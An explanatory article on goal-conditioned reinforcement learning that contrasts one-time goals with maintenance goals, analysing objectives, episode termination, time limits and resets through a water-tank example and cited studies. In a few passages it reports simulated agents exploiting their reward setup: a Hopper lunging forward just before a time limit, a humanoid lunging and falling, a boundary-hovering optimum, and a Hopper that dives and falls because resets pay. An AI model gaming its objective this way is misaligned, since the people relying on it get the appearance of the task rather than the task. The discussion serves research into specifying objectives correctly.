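# Maintenance and homeostatic tasks versus one-time goal reaching in goal-conditioned agents

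## Goal-reaching agents and wishes that never finish

A goal-conditioned agent is a learning program that takes in the current state of its surroundings and a goal, then outputs an action that should help reach the goal. Its developers train it on many goals before anyone has a particular job for it. A user then gives it a goal, which it pursues without further training. Typical examples are a simulated robot arm that pushes a block to a chosen spot and a simulated four-legged robot that walks to a chosen position.

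Most goals given to goal-conditioned agents have an end. The survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) lists about thirty widely used test tasks, and most involve getting something to a target place, such as an arm to a position or a toy into a tray. But in one task a simulated cheetah must keep running at a given speed, and in a few others the target moves, in one case around a circle.

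People also want machines to do things that never finish, such as keeping a boiler at pressure or running a pump every hour for as long as the building stands. These are continuing wishes. Whether an agent that learned to reach goals can carry them out depends on details of its training that the term "goal-conditioned" does not specify.

### States, actions and rewards

One simple example is a tank that can hold ten units of water and has a valve with three settings. The level rises by one unit per time step on *fill*, falls by one on *drain*, and stays the same on *shut*. In a harder version, a leak occasionally removes a unit. The tank is a simplified variant of one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), where a controller opens and closes the inflow to a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry.

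Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. The *state* is what the agent needs to know about the present, here the water level. The *action* is the valve setting, and the *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. Training adjusts the policy so that the sum of future rewards, the *return*, becomes as large as possible:

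G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish sooner. Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the interaction ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, the agent plans as if it had about 20 steps left, just long enough to fill the tank from empty and drain it again.

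The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state. It equals the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state. This recursion lets a learning algorithm pass credit backwards from a good outcome to the steps that led to it.

An *episode* is one stretch of experience, from a starting state to a stop. Murphy distinguishes episodic tasks, which end when the system enters a terminal state, from continual tasks, in which the agent could go on forever. Formally, a terminal state leads only to itself and gives no further reward. Sometimes an episode stops only because it reaches the experimenter's time limit, and the task itself would have continued.

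### Training on goals

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) describes a training loop that later work still follows. Each episode starts with a randomly drawn state and goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. At every step, the policy receives the state and the goal and picks an action. A test then checks whether the new state satisfies the goal, usually with some tolerance, such as whether a block is within a small distance ε of the target. The reward is 0 if the goal is satisfied and −1 if it is not. Other researchers use 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

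An untrained agent hardly ever reaches its goal, so nearly every step earns the same −1 and the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Hindsight relabelling addresses this by treating the state that an episode did reach as though it had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

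In the tank, the level starts at 2 and the goal is 9. A clumsy agent works the valve so that the level goes 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 before the episode stops, and all four steps earn −1. The training program stores the episode as it happened, then stores a second copy with the goal changed from 9 to 5. In the copy, the last step, from 4 to 5 on *fill*, earns 0. The recursion spreads value backwards from this one success, so when the goal is 5, filling is good at level 4 and therefore also at level 3. The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how water behaves. But the copy also stops when the level reaches 5, so it contains no example of what to do at level 5 when 5 is the goal.

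Relabelling can have a large effect. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the goal is some other row. A standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it managed 50 bits, even though a row of that length has about 10¹⁵ possible states. Because every action flips a bit, an agent that has just matched the target must spoil the match on its next move, so success on this puzzle is evidence only about reaching a goal, not about staying there.

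Researchers still regularly use relabelling. *GCHR* (2025) builds on it so that agents learn from fewer trials, and *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) uses it for agents that must complete several goals in a row.

One reason to train an agent on goals that no user has asked for is that rewards are hard to write. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention an earlier project whose designers had to weight five fairly complicated terms against each other to get a robot to stack one brick on another. Checking whether a state matches the goal works for every goal and needs no such tuning. Another reason is that the agent can reuse what it learns. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that invent their own goals and practise them without outside reward. These agents learn a repertoire of skills indexed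 by goal, so a user who wants the tank at 7 and a user who wants it at 3 can call on the same policy. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) discusses goal-conditioned training alongside a related family of methods that prepare the agent for rewards a user specifies later.

### Four requests to a water tank

Suppose the tank's owner makes four requests of the finished agent.

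| Request | It succeeds if | What a finite record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reach level 5 | the level is 5 at some step | success, at the first such step |
| Stay at 5 | the level is 5 at every step from arrival on | a lapse, but never completion |
| Keep the level between 4 and 6 | the level is 4, 5 or 6 at every step | a breach, but never completion |
| Fill and drain every 20 steps | the level goes from 0 to 10 and back in every block of 20 steps | a missed cycle, but never completion |

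Only the request to reach level 5 can be completed. Once the level has been 5, nothing that happens later can undo the success. With the other three requests, the next step matters as much as the first, however many have gone well. Alshiekh and colleagues write the requirements on their hot-water tank in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, and each bound on the level begins with an operator that means "always". A single overflow disproves a statement like "the tank never overflows", but no period without an overflow, however long, can prove it.

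The three continuing wishes also differ from one another. Staying at 5 means keeping the level within a band of zero width, so if the owner tolerates an error of one unit, it becomes the same wish as keeping the level between 4 and 6. The difference between the two matters if the valve's *shut* setting jams, because the level must then move at every step. No policy can hold it at 5, but one that repeats 5, 6, 5, 4 can keep it between 4 and 6 indefinitely. The cycle differs from both because no level is right or wrong in itself. At level 5, the valve should be on *fill* during the first half of the cycle and on *drain* during the second, and the agent cannot work out from the level alone which half it is in.

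An older tradition in artificial intelligence builds this division into agents that hold explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Such an agent usually drops an achievement goal once it is met, but keeps a maintenance goal. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to keep its battery at 30% or more. The rover can react by stopping to recharge once the charge has fallen too low, or act ahead of time by driving more slowly. Neither action completes the goal, which lapses only when the rover has explored everything on its list and the battery no longer matters.

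A continuing wish never finishes, so tests measure the agent over a fixed number of steps. The usual measure for goal-conditioned agents is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent is at the goal at least once. For staying, the natural measure is the time at goal, the number of steps the agent spends there. The two measures can differ widely. If the goal is to keep a tank at level 5, an agent that holds that level for only one step in every 100-step episode has a success rate of 100% and a time at goal of one step per episode.

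### Stating a wish and carrying it out

An agent can fail the tank's owner in two ways. Its goal language, the set of things it accepts as goals, may be unable to express the wish, or the language may express it but the trained policy may do something else. Colas and colleagues make a related distinction between two parts of a goal's meaning, the function that checks whether the agent has achieved the goal and the policy that determines how the agent pursues it.

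If an agent's goals are single water levels, its owner enters 5 both to make the level reach 5 and to keep it there. In the rover's software, a programmer marks a goal as one to achieve or one to maintain. Here the input is the same for both wishes, so the agent's past training determines which one it acts on. The owner cannot enter the band from 4 to 6 as a goal, though an agent that happens to stay at 5 also keeps the level within it. With the jammed valve, "stay at 5" is still a clear instruction, but no agent could obey it.

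A richer goal language helps with some wishes more than others. In the framework of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a goal can be any yes-or-no test on a state, so "between 4 and 6" is as good a goal as "exactly 5". Their method assumes that for any state, the program can find a goal that the state satisfies, because relabelling writes that goal into the copied experience. A water level of 5 satisfies "between 4 and 6", but no single level can satisfy "fill and drain every 20 steps" or show that the water has stayed within a band. Ordinary relabelling can therefore produce examples of being in the band, but not of staying there or of cycling.

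Colas and colleagues define goals more broadly, allowing a goal to constrain "one or several consecutive states". The user can also change the goal while the agent is running. *BeJEPA* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid body, uses one fixed goal to reach a pose and a succession of goals to follow a movement. An owner could likewise get the 20-step cycle from the tank by giving the agent a new target level at each step. But the cycle would then be in the owner's schedule, and the agent would only be following it.

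### Three choices in the training

The agent's behavior after the level reaches 5 depends first on what its training objective counts. A first-arrival objective measures only when the agent first reaches the goal. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an earlier method of this type ignored what happened afterwards, and replaces the single arrival with several consecutive steps at the goal. *ChronoSRL* (2026) has the agent predict how close it will stay to the goal over time. An occupancy objective counts every step at the goal, with later steps discounted, and *ViSA* (2026) defines the value of a goal this way from the start.

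Whether episodes end at the goal also matters. In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025) observe that a maze task ends when the agent reaches the goal, whereas in pole balancing the agent must keep the pole upright at the goal until the episode ends. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025), which deals with planning problems, makes every goal state terminal. If every training episode for the tank ends at the goal, the agent never operates the valve at level 5 with 5 as its goal. When a user later leaves it running at level 5, its behavior will be a by-product of what it learned about other levels and other goals.

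The designer also chooses what can serve as a goal: a level, a band of levels, a run of consecutive states, or a sequence that changes with time. This choice limits which tasks the agent can be given, regardless of the objective and episode length. An agent whose only goals are single levels may well stay at 5 if its objective counts the steps there and its episodes continue after arrival, but its owner cannot ask for the 20-step cycle by naming one level.

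## What the training objective rewards after arrival

Most work on goal-conditioned agents uses one of three objectives, which score the agent in much the same way until it reaches the goal but differently afterwards. Let s_t be the state at step t, counting from 0, let g be the goal, and let T be the first step at which the agent is at g, with T infinite if it never gets there. E stands for the average over chance events.

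The *stochastic shortest path* problem gives the agent a penalty of 1 for each step before it arrives. The total penalty is T, so training aims to minimize E[T]. *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, an article on ICLR Blogposts, lists the other conditions. There is no discounting, and only policies that eventually reach the goal are allowed, because any other policy would have an infinite penalty. The goal is also absorbing, so an agent at g stays there whatever action it takes.

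*Discounted first arrival* is E[γ^T], where T is the step at which the agent first reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at the goal scores 1, one that arrives after ten steps scores 0.35, and one that never arrives scores 0. Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021), in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, compute this number for every pair of states under a given policy. Minimizing E[T] and maximizing E[γ^T] can favor different policies when arrival times are uncertain. If one policy always arrives at step 5 and another arrives at step 1 or step 10 with equal chances, the first has the lower average arrival time, 5 against 5.5, but the second has the higher discounted score, 0.62 against 0.59. Both are still first-arrival objectives, since neither formula includes anything that happens after step T.

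*Discounted occupancy* counts every step at the goal:

E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = g)]

Here 1(s_t = g) equals 1 if the agent is at the goal at step t and 0 otherwise. Computing this sum for all states gives the policy's successor measure. Contrastive reinforcement learning maximises the same sum. This family of methods learns by distinguishing states in an episode's real future from states that occurred elsewhere.

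### Two routes to one goal

Suppose that an agent can take either of two routes. Route A touches the goal at step 2, after which the agent slides off and can never return. Route B arrives at step 4 and lets the agent stay. Route A has the smaller number of steps to the goal. With γ = 0.9 it also has the higher discounted first arrival, 0.9² = 0.81 against 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Occupancy reverses the order. Route A still scores 0.81, for its single step at the goal, while route B scores

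γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ) = 0.656/0.1 = 6.56

Moskovitz and colleagues use a similar pair of policies on a grid. One reaches the goal slowly and then re-enters it forever, while the other gets there quickly and never comes back.

An occupancy objective can favour a brief visit to the goal over a lasting stay. Route A scores higher when γ² > γ⁴/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ² + γ < 1 and holds for any discount factor below about 0.618. At that value, the agent's effective planning horizon is about 2.6 steps, so a goal four steps away is worth little, however long the agent could stay there.

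Discount factors in practice are much higher, so a single touch of the goal counts for little. A route that holds the goal forever still beats one touch if it arrives up to 21 steps later with γ = 0.9, or up to 458 steps later with γ = 0.99. Longer visits are harder to beat. With γ = 0.9, staying at the goal for ten steps and never returning scores higher than arriving five steps later and staying forever. An owner who wants the tank at level 5 for years would prefer the permanent stay. As γ approaches 1, the permanent stay scores higher, because the ranking then depends on the share of all future time that the agent spends at the goal.

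An objective can also fall between counting only the first visit and counting every visit in full. *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (Moskovitz, 2023) studies rewards that shrink as the agent returns for more, as they do for an animal feeding at a patch. If each further step at the goal is worth a fraction λ of the step before, apart from discounting, route B scores γ⁴/(1 − λγ). With γ = 0.9, route B overtakes route A once λ passes 0.21, so even a fairly small reward for staying is enough to change the choice here.

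Moskovitz and colleagues also show in a simulation that the two objectives can lead to different policies. They used a version of MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill, and each policy applied a fixed engine power. After 20,000 practice steps without reward, the agent had to pick the policy that would reach a randomly chosen spot soonest. Low-power policies had the highest occupancy because the car moved slowly near the spot and spent many steps there, but high-power policies got there first. Choosing by occupancy therefore produced a poor choice and a large overestimate of its value, while choosing by first arrival came close to the best possible result. First arrival was the right measure because the task was to arrive quickly. If the task were to stay near the spot, occupancy would be the better measure.

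### What a reward of −1 does

The common reward of −1 away from the goal and 0 at the goal looks like a charge for travel time, and so like a first-arrival objective. Whether it is one depends on what happens at the goal. The reward at step t equals 1(s_t = g) − 1, so if the episode goes on forever, the return is

Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = g) − 1/(1 − γ)

The second term is the same for every policy, so subtracting it lowers every score by the same amount. Policies therefore rank in the same order under the −1 reward as under occupancy. With γ = 0.9, route A's score falls from 0.81 to −9.19 and route B's from 6.56 to −3.44.

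If the episode ends at the goal, the return becomes −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends only on T and is highest for the policy with the highest discounted first arrival. Route B's return is still −3.44, because an agent that stays at the goal receives no further penalty even if the episode continues. Route A's return improves from −9.19 to −1.90, because the episode ends before the agent slides off.

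The table gives the scores for three reward schemes that differ only by a constant.

| Reward per step | Episode continues at the goal | Episode ends at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | A 0.81, B 6.56 | A 0.81, B 0.66 |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | A −9.19, B −3.44 | A −1.90, B −3.44 |
| 2 at the goal, 1 elsewhere | A 10.81, B 16.56 | A 3.52, B 4.75 |

When episodes continue after the goal is reached, B ranks first under every scheme. When they end at the goal, A ranks first under the two schemes that *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* gives as the usual ways to model a planning problem. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0 therefore doesn't change the ranking in either column, but ending the episode at the goal does.

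The third scheme, however, can favor never arriving if arrival ends the episode. It gives 1 for every step spent away from the goal and 2 at the goal, so an agent that never arrives collects 10, more than it can then get from either route. *SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on spacecraft docking, proves a similar result for a model with three states: far away, on the boundary of the goal, and in the goal. If the goal is absorbing and gives no reward while the boundary gives a positive reward, staying at the boundary forever yields more than entering at any time, because the agent receives no reward after it enters.

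Even a small chance of termination at the goal can make hovering at the boundary the better choice. *SCoCaT* also considers a goal that the agent can leave, with a boundary that gives 99% of the goal's reward per step. Staying at the goal is better until the training method attaches a probability of termination to the goal and none to the boundary. If γ = 0.9 and the goal gives a reward of 1 per step, a 1% chance of ending after each step reduces the value of staying there from 10 to about 9.2, while hovering is worth 9.9. So when arrival can end the episode, the level of the reward matters as well as the differences between states.

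### A distance or a visit density

The value an agent learns for a goal has two common interpretations. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) describes one as a distance, the expected number of steps to the goal, and the other as a scaled probability of future states. Only the distance interpretation assumes that trajectories end at the goal.

With the −1 reward, termination at the goal and no randomness, the number of steps d can be recovered from the value V:

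d = ln(1 + (1 − γ)V)/ln γ

When the episode ends at the goal, the formula correctly converts route B's value of −3.44 to 4 steps and route A's −1.90 to 2. It fails if the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. Route A's value is then −9.19, which the formula converts to about 24 steps, although the agent is two steps from the goal. The value is low because the agent cannot stay at the goal, which a distance does not measure.

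Distances appeal to designers because they obey the triangle inequality, which means the shortest path from one state to another is never longer than a path through a third. Methods that build this rule into the value function can use estimates of short distances to estimate long ones. But the distance from any state to itself is 0, so the agent's value on reaching a goal is 0 whether it can stay there or is forced to leave.

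*Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) interprets the occupancy, multiplied by 1 − γ, as the probability that the agent is at the goal at a random future step, where step t is drawn with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. With γ = 0.9, this probability is 8.1% for route A and 65.6% for route B. In a continuous space, the probability of being at one exact point is zero, so the quantity is a probability density instead.

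Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates this density without computing any rewards. The training program takes a state and an action from a recorded episode, picks a later state from the same episode, and mixes that later state with others from the batch. A neural network, the *critic*, learns to give the true later state a high score and the others low scores. If the agent stays in one state for 50 steps, that state can come up as the true later state 50 times, whereas a state the agent passes through can come up only once. Spending more time in a state therefore raises its score. The policy learns to choose actions for which the critic gives the requested goal a high score.

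Route B's density, 65.6%, equals its discounted first arrival. The two are equal for any agent that stays at the goal after arriving, because its occupancy is γ^T/(1 − γ), and multiplying by 1 − γ gives γ^T. If the goal is absorbing, they are therefore equal for every policy, and a paper can describe its objective as occupancy while still training for first arrival. *GCHR* assumes that an agent at the goal remains there "regardless of actions taken", partly so that it can interpret values in terms of occupancy. Under that assumption, route A's density rises from 8.1% to 81%, because the calculation includes time at the goal that the agent does not actually spend there.

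### Does the standard objective already include staying?

The ICLR Blogposts article claims that the best behavior in goal-conditioned learning is generally to reach the goal and then stay there as long as possible, because such problems typically have infinite horizons and the agent can still move after it arrives. If this were true of goal-conditioned agents in general, staying at the goal would need no special treatment.

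The article's formula, discounted occupancy, rewards an agent for staying at the goal after it arrives. It doesn't always favour the longest stay, because discounting can give a higher value to a shorter stay that begins sooner. Bortkiewicz and colleagues use the same formula, and so does *ViSA*, although *ViSA* describes the value as "cumulative reachability", which could suggest that only arrival counts.

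The training procedure of Andrychowicz and colleagues also supports the claim, though its reward of −1 for each step away from the goal might suggest otherwise. Episodes run to full length even if the agent reaches the goal early, and the discount factor of 0.98 applies to every transition, including the last. Values therefore range from −50, for an agent that is never at the goal, to 0, for one that is always there. In one task, a robot arm lifts a box to a point in the air and succeeds if the box is within 7 cm of that point at the end of the episode. An arm that reached the point early and then let go of the box would fail. The trained agents succeeded almost every time, which is some evidence that they had learned to hold the box in place. The box-pushing task is less informative, because a box on a table stays where the arm leaves it.

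Much of the field, however, has from early on used objectives that ignore what happens after arrival. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single value function over many goals. They gave a reward of 1 on entering the goal and set the discount factor to 0 there, so nothing after arrival counted. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward of −1 per step, ends the episode at the goal, and states its aim as arriving in the fewest steps. Yang and Pajarinen also end their trajectories at the goal.

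*Survival Reinforcement Learning* shows how one added assumption changes the objective. It begins with the −1 reward over an infinite horizon, which by itself is an occupancy objective. It then describes how an earlier method assumed that every goal is absorbing and so obtained

V = −Σ γ^t · Pr(T > t)

Here Pr(T > t) is the probability that the agent has not arrived by step t, apart from a small difference in how the paper numbers its steps. The sum contains no term for leaving the goal. The paper distinguishes earlier contrastive methods, which train the agent to reach the goal and stabilise there, from a second group that leaves behavior after arrival "unmodeled".

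Some sources describe one objective in words and give a formula for the other. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of test tasks for agents that learn from recorded data, describes the aim as reaching any state from any other in the fewest steps, but its formula is the discounted sum of steps at the goal, up to the end of the episode. In the two-route example, the description selects route A and the formula selects route B. The OGBench tests end as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that would have stayed there gets the same score as one that would have fallen over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still ends its OGBench episodes this way.

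The claim is therefore right about one mathematical formulation and the methods that follow it, but it can't be assumed to hold for every agent called goal-conditioned. The article makes several changes to turn goal-conditioned learning into a stochastic shortest path problem, and the absorbing goal is the one that removes later steps from the score. Whether later steps count for a particular agent depends on what its learning rule multiplies the next state's value by when the agent has reached the goal. They count if this factor is γ, but not if it is 0, as in the rule of Schaul and colleagues.

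There are good reasons to use 0. Schaul and colleagues mention waypoints, where one policy stops on arrival and another can take over. Moskovitz and colleagues consider rewards that an agent can collect only once, such as food or an object to pick up. Some goals are also absorbing, such as a part that snaps into a slot. The assumption causes trouble when the agent can leave the physical goal and the user wants it to stay.

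### At an absorbing goal, every action ties

Written as recursions, with s′ for the next state, the value F for discounted first arrival and the value M for discounted occupancy are

F(s) = 1 if s = g, and otherwise γE[F(s′)]

M(s) = 1(s = g) + γE[M(s′)]

With the water tank at level 5, a goal of 5, γ = 0.9 and no leak, *shut* is worth 10 under occupancy. Choosing *fill* or *drain* and then going straight back to 5 loses the agent one step at the goal and is worth 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1, so *shut* is the best action and training can find it. Under first arrival, all three actions are worth exactly 1, because F at the goal does not depend on s′.

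Many policies for the tank are therefore optimal when only first arrival is rewarded. A policy that shuts the valve at level 5, one that opens the drain there and one that picks a setting there at random all score the same from every starting level. The objective provides no basis for choosing between them, so more data, a larger network or a perfect optimiser could not help. When an agent has learned an action badly, by contrast, a best action exists and further training can bring the agent closer to it. If an agent with an absorbing goal drains the tank at level 5, it has made no mistake by its training objective.

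The network still outputs something at level 5. It has learned to fill at level 4 and drain at level 6, so if the valve can open by degrees, its output at 5 may well fall between the two, leaving the valve nearly shut. The agent would then hold the level fairly well, but by luck, and a different network with the same score might not.

The tie applies only at the goal, level 5, where the objective leaves open what the agent does. At level 6, the best action is to drain. If the owner leaves the program running after arrival, an optimal first-arrival agent that leaves level 5 will therefore return immediately. At worst it spends every other step at level 5, and without leaks it never leaves the band from 4 to 6. This would satisfy an owner who had asked only for that band, even though nobody trained the agent to stay.

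Route A has no such second chance, and the first-arrival objective makes matters worse by rewarding the fastest arrival. The quickest way to a point is often *bang-bang control*, which always pushes at full force in one direction or another. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent trained this way has no incentive to slow down on arrival, and in its simulations a humanoid lunges at the target and falls. The form of the goal can reduce this problem. Park and colleagues use complete states as goals, so a goal that includes zero velocity requires the agent to arrive at rest. If the goal is only a position, arriving at full speed satisfies it just as well. The agent then leaves the goal in a state, such as toppling forward at speed, that it may never have met in training if every episode stopped on arrival. The best action under the objective is then to return to the goal as fast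 as possible, but the agent may have had no chance to learn how.

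## Episode ends, time limits and resets

Many training programs let an episode continue after the agent reaches its goal, stop it at a fixed limit, such as 50 or 1,000 steps, then return the robot to a standard position and start again. This routine assumes that the task lasts a fixed number of steps, that nothing after the cut-off matters, that every attempt starts from a familiar state, and that one check can establish success. These assumptions are reasonable for a goal that can be completed, but each can cause problems when the goal is to maintain a condition.

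### Tasks that end at a fixed step

Some tasks last a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, and the best behavior then changes as the end approaches. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the agent receives any penalty. To learn this policy, the agent needs to know how much time is left.

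The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues told the agent how many of its 300 time steps remained, and it learned to hop and then throw itself forward just before the end. This gained a little distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

A fixed horizon causes the most trouble for maintenance goals. Suppose a rover must keep its battery above 30% and trains in 50-step episodes. At step 45, it has no reason to recharge if the charge will stay above 30% for five more steps. It could meet the requirement in every training episode and still run flat soon after it is deployed without a time limit.

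A single check for success can miss the same kind of failure. If the water level is measured only at step 50, a level of 5 passes even if the tank overflowed at step 20. A single check also can't test the 20-step cycle, because no level in the cycle is wrong in itself. The choice of test matters even when the test doesn't affect the reward, because developers may use it to decide which version of an agent to keep.

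### A time limit mistaken for an end

Most time limits are only a convenience. They stop an untrained agent from wandering in circles and let it practise from many different starting points. They cause problems when the learning program treats them as the end of the task.

Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Holding the goal forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Counting only the next 50 steps gives

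(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 39.5

The missing 60.5 is the value of every step after the fiftieth. Leaving it out can change how policies rank, because policies that get more of their reward later lose more value. For example, a robot arm might lift a box to a target with either a hasty grip or a careful one. The hasty grip gets the box there at step 10 and drops it at step 50. The careful grip takes until step 20 and never drops it. Over the first 50 steps, the hasty grip is worth 29.9 and the careful grip 21.3. With all later steps included, the hasty grip is still worth 29.9, but the careful grip is worth 81.8. An agent trained on only the first 50 steps would therefore learn the hasty grip.

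Many agents also have no information about the time left, which distorts the values further. Pardo and colleagues point out that if such an agent spends a whole episode of T steps in one state, the episode appears to end there once every T steps. With T = 50, this amounts to a 2% chance of termination after each step. An agent that learns from one step at a time then values holding the goal at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 33.6.

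The states where the agent is when time runs out appear to risk ending the task, and an agent that is good at reaching goals will usually be at its goal by then. If it travels for 40 steps and holds the goal for the last ten, one in ten of its steps at the goal seems to end the task. The value of holding the goal falls to 9.2, although the goal itself has not changed.

### Estimating the value beyond the cut-off

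The repair uses the agent's own value estimates. When an episode stops after k steps because of a time limit, the learning program adds the estimated value of the last state, discounted by k steps:

value = rewards before the cut-off + γᵏ × V(last state)

For an agent holding the goal, this gives 39.5 + 0.605 × 100 = 100, the correct value. Using one estimate to improve another is called *bootstrapping*. The program should leave out the last term only when the task itself has ended. Andrychowicz and colleagues effectively followed this rule when they applied their discount factor to every transition, including the last.

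Pardo and colleagues tested the repair in 2017 on a small grid with two goals, one giving a reward of 50 and the other 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as an end always headed for the nearer goal. With the repair, the agent headed for the more valuable goal, even from cells too far away to reach it within one episode. Its value estimates combined experience from short episodes, which let it plan routes longer than any one episode.

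The most important result for continuing wishes came from Hopper, where the agent with the repair trained on episodes of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, the agent pushed a cube to a target, which then moved. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but in 1,000-step tests the agent with the repair reached far more targets than the standard agent. Short episodes can therefore be enough to learn a continuing behavior if the learning rule handles the cut-off correctly.

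For years many programs did not distinguish between episodes that ended because the task was over and episodes cut off by a time limit. Gym, a widely used library of test tasks, returned a single signal, "done", for both. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on a standard learning algorithm handled the difference correctly. The library now returns a separate signal for each case. Its developers rejected designs that would have kept old programs running, because users would then have had no prompt to fix them. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* still warns users not to use the old signal to decide whether to bootstrap.

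The difference between a time limit and the end of a task matters for goal-conditioned agents because some of their standard tasks already require keeping a goal satisfied. The Farama Foundation describes a task in which a robot gripper moves to a target as having an infinite horizon, although recording stops after 50 steps by default. In the foundation's *Push* task, the robot must keep a block at its target indefinitely. A learning program that treats the time limit as the end of the task turns such a task into a 50-step one.

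Bootstrapping depends on a good estimate of the last state's value. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states so that the agent explores enough to form one. If a long run takes the agent to states it never reached in training, it has little to base the estimate on.

### What resets do for the agent

A user who gives a robot a task that never finishes usually can't return it to its starting position every few minutes. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained four common algorithms, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, on five simulated robot tasks without resets, for ten runs of three million steps each. In all five tasks, the robot could in principle recover from any position it was likely to be in. They then repeated the training with random resets at three rates, from one in 100 steps to one in 10,000.

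The agents generally learned better with resets. In Swimmer, where a snake-like robot must move forward, resets improved SAC's final reward rate by 1,384%, measured from the level of a random policy. The gain was 201% for standing up a humanoid and 150% for a four-legged robot. The comparison favors resets somewhat because it uses the best of the three reset rates. SAC gained only about 5% in reaching a target with an arm and nothing in pushing an object to a target. Even without resets, the target in the reaching task changed every 50 steps and the object's position in the pushing task changed every 100, which may have had some of the same effect as a reset.

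Wan and colleagues traced the benefit of resets to two causes. Resets got the humanoid out of a small set of low positions that its algorithm explored too little to escape. In the swimmer, one angle had no limit and drifted from 0 to about −50 radians over the first million steps, so the agent kept encountering values it had never seen. Resets kept that angle near its starting value.

The researchers remedied the second problem by wrapping the angle so that a full turn brought it back to the same number. SAC then improved by 1,027% without any resets, and DDPG and TD3 also improved greatly. The robot's movements and the physics were unchanged. An agent that has to repeat a movement for a long time can therefore fail because a number in its input keeps growing, even if the movement is easy.

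Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, separate two events that usually happen together, the end of an episode and the reset of the robot's body. They first rewrote SAC to learn from an unbroken stream of experience but kept the resets. This version performed about as well as the usual one once they had adjusted some of the reward functions. When they removed the time-based resets from a task in which a robot arm had to reach one target after another, most of the ten runs learned much more slowly or failed. The arm often stayed still or got stuck at a joint limit.

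The researchers suspected that some actions had acquired much higher estimated values than others, so the agent kept choosing them and stopped exploring. To test part of this idea, they replaced the learned estimates with random ones. The arm explored when they drew new estimates at every step, but stopped reaching targets when they drew one set and kept it. Layer normalization, which evens out the signals inside the network, restored the lost performance. A rule that made the agent act more randomly whenever its average reward over the last 100 steps had not risen also restored it.

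They also tried these repairs on a maintenance task with a real robot arm, which had to keep a ball on a screen from falling below a line. The arm learned to do this without resets under the randomness rule, but layer normalization led to emergency stops. Each method had only one run, so this is weak evidence about which is better. In simulation, the randomness rule alone failed to keep a pole upright, possibly because it adds randomness when the reward is steady, even if the agent is already holding the pole perfectly. The rule worked on this task when combined with layer normalization.

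### When falling over pays

Some resets happen because of the robot's state, for example when it falls. If the agent can collect reward after such a reset, falling may become part of its strategy. Farrahi and Mahmood's Hopper learned to dive forward, fall and dive again, because diving is faster than hopping. They corrected this by adding a penalty of 500 for each fall and removing a constant reward for staying up.

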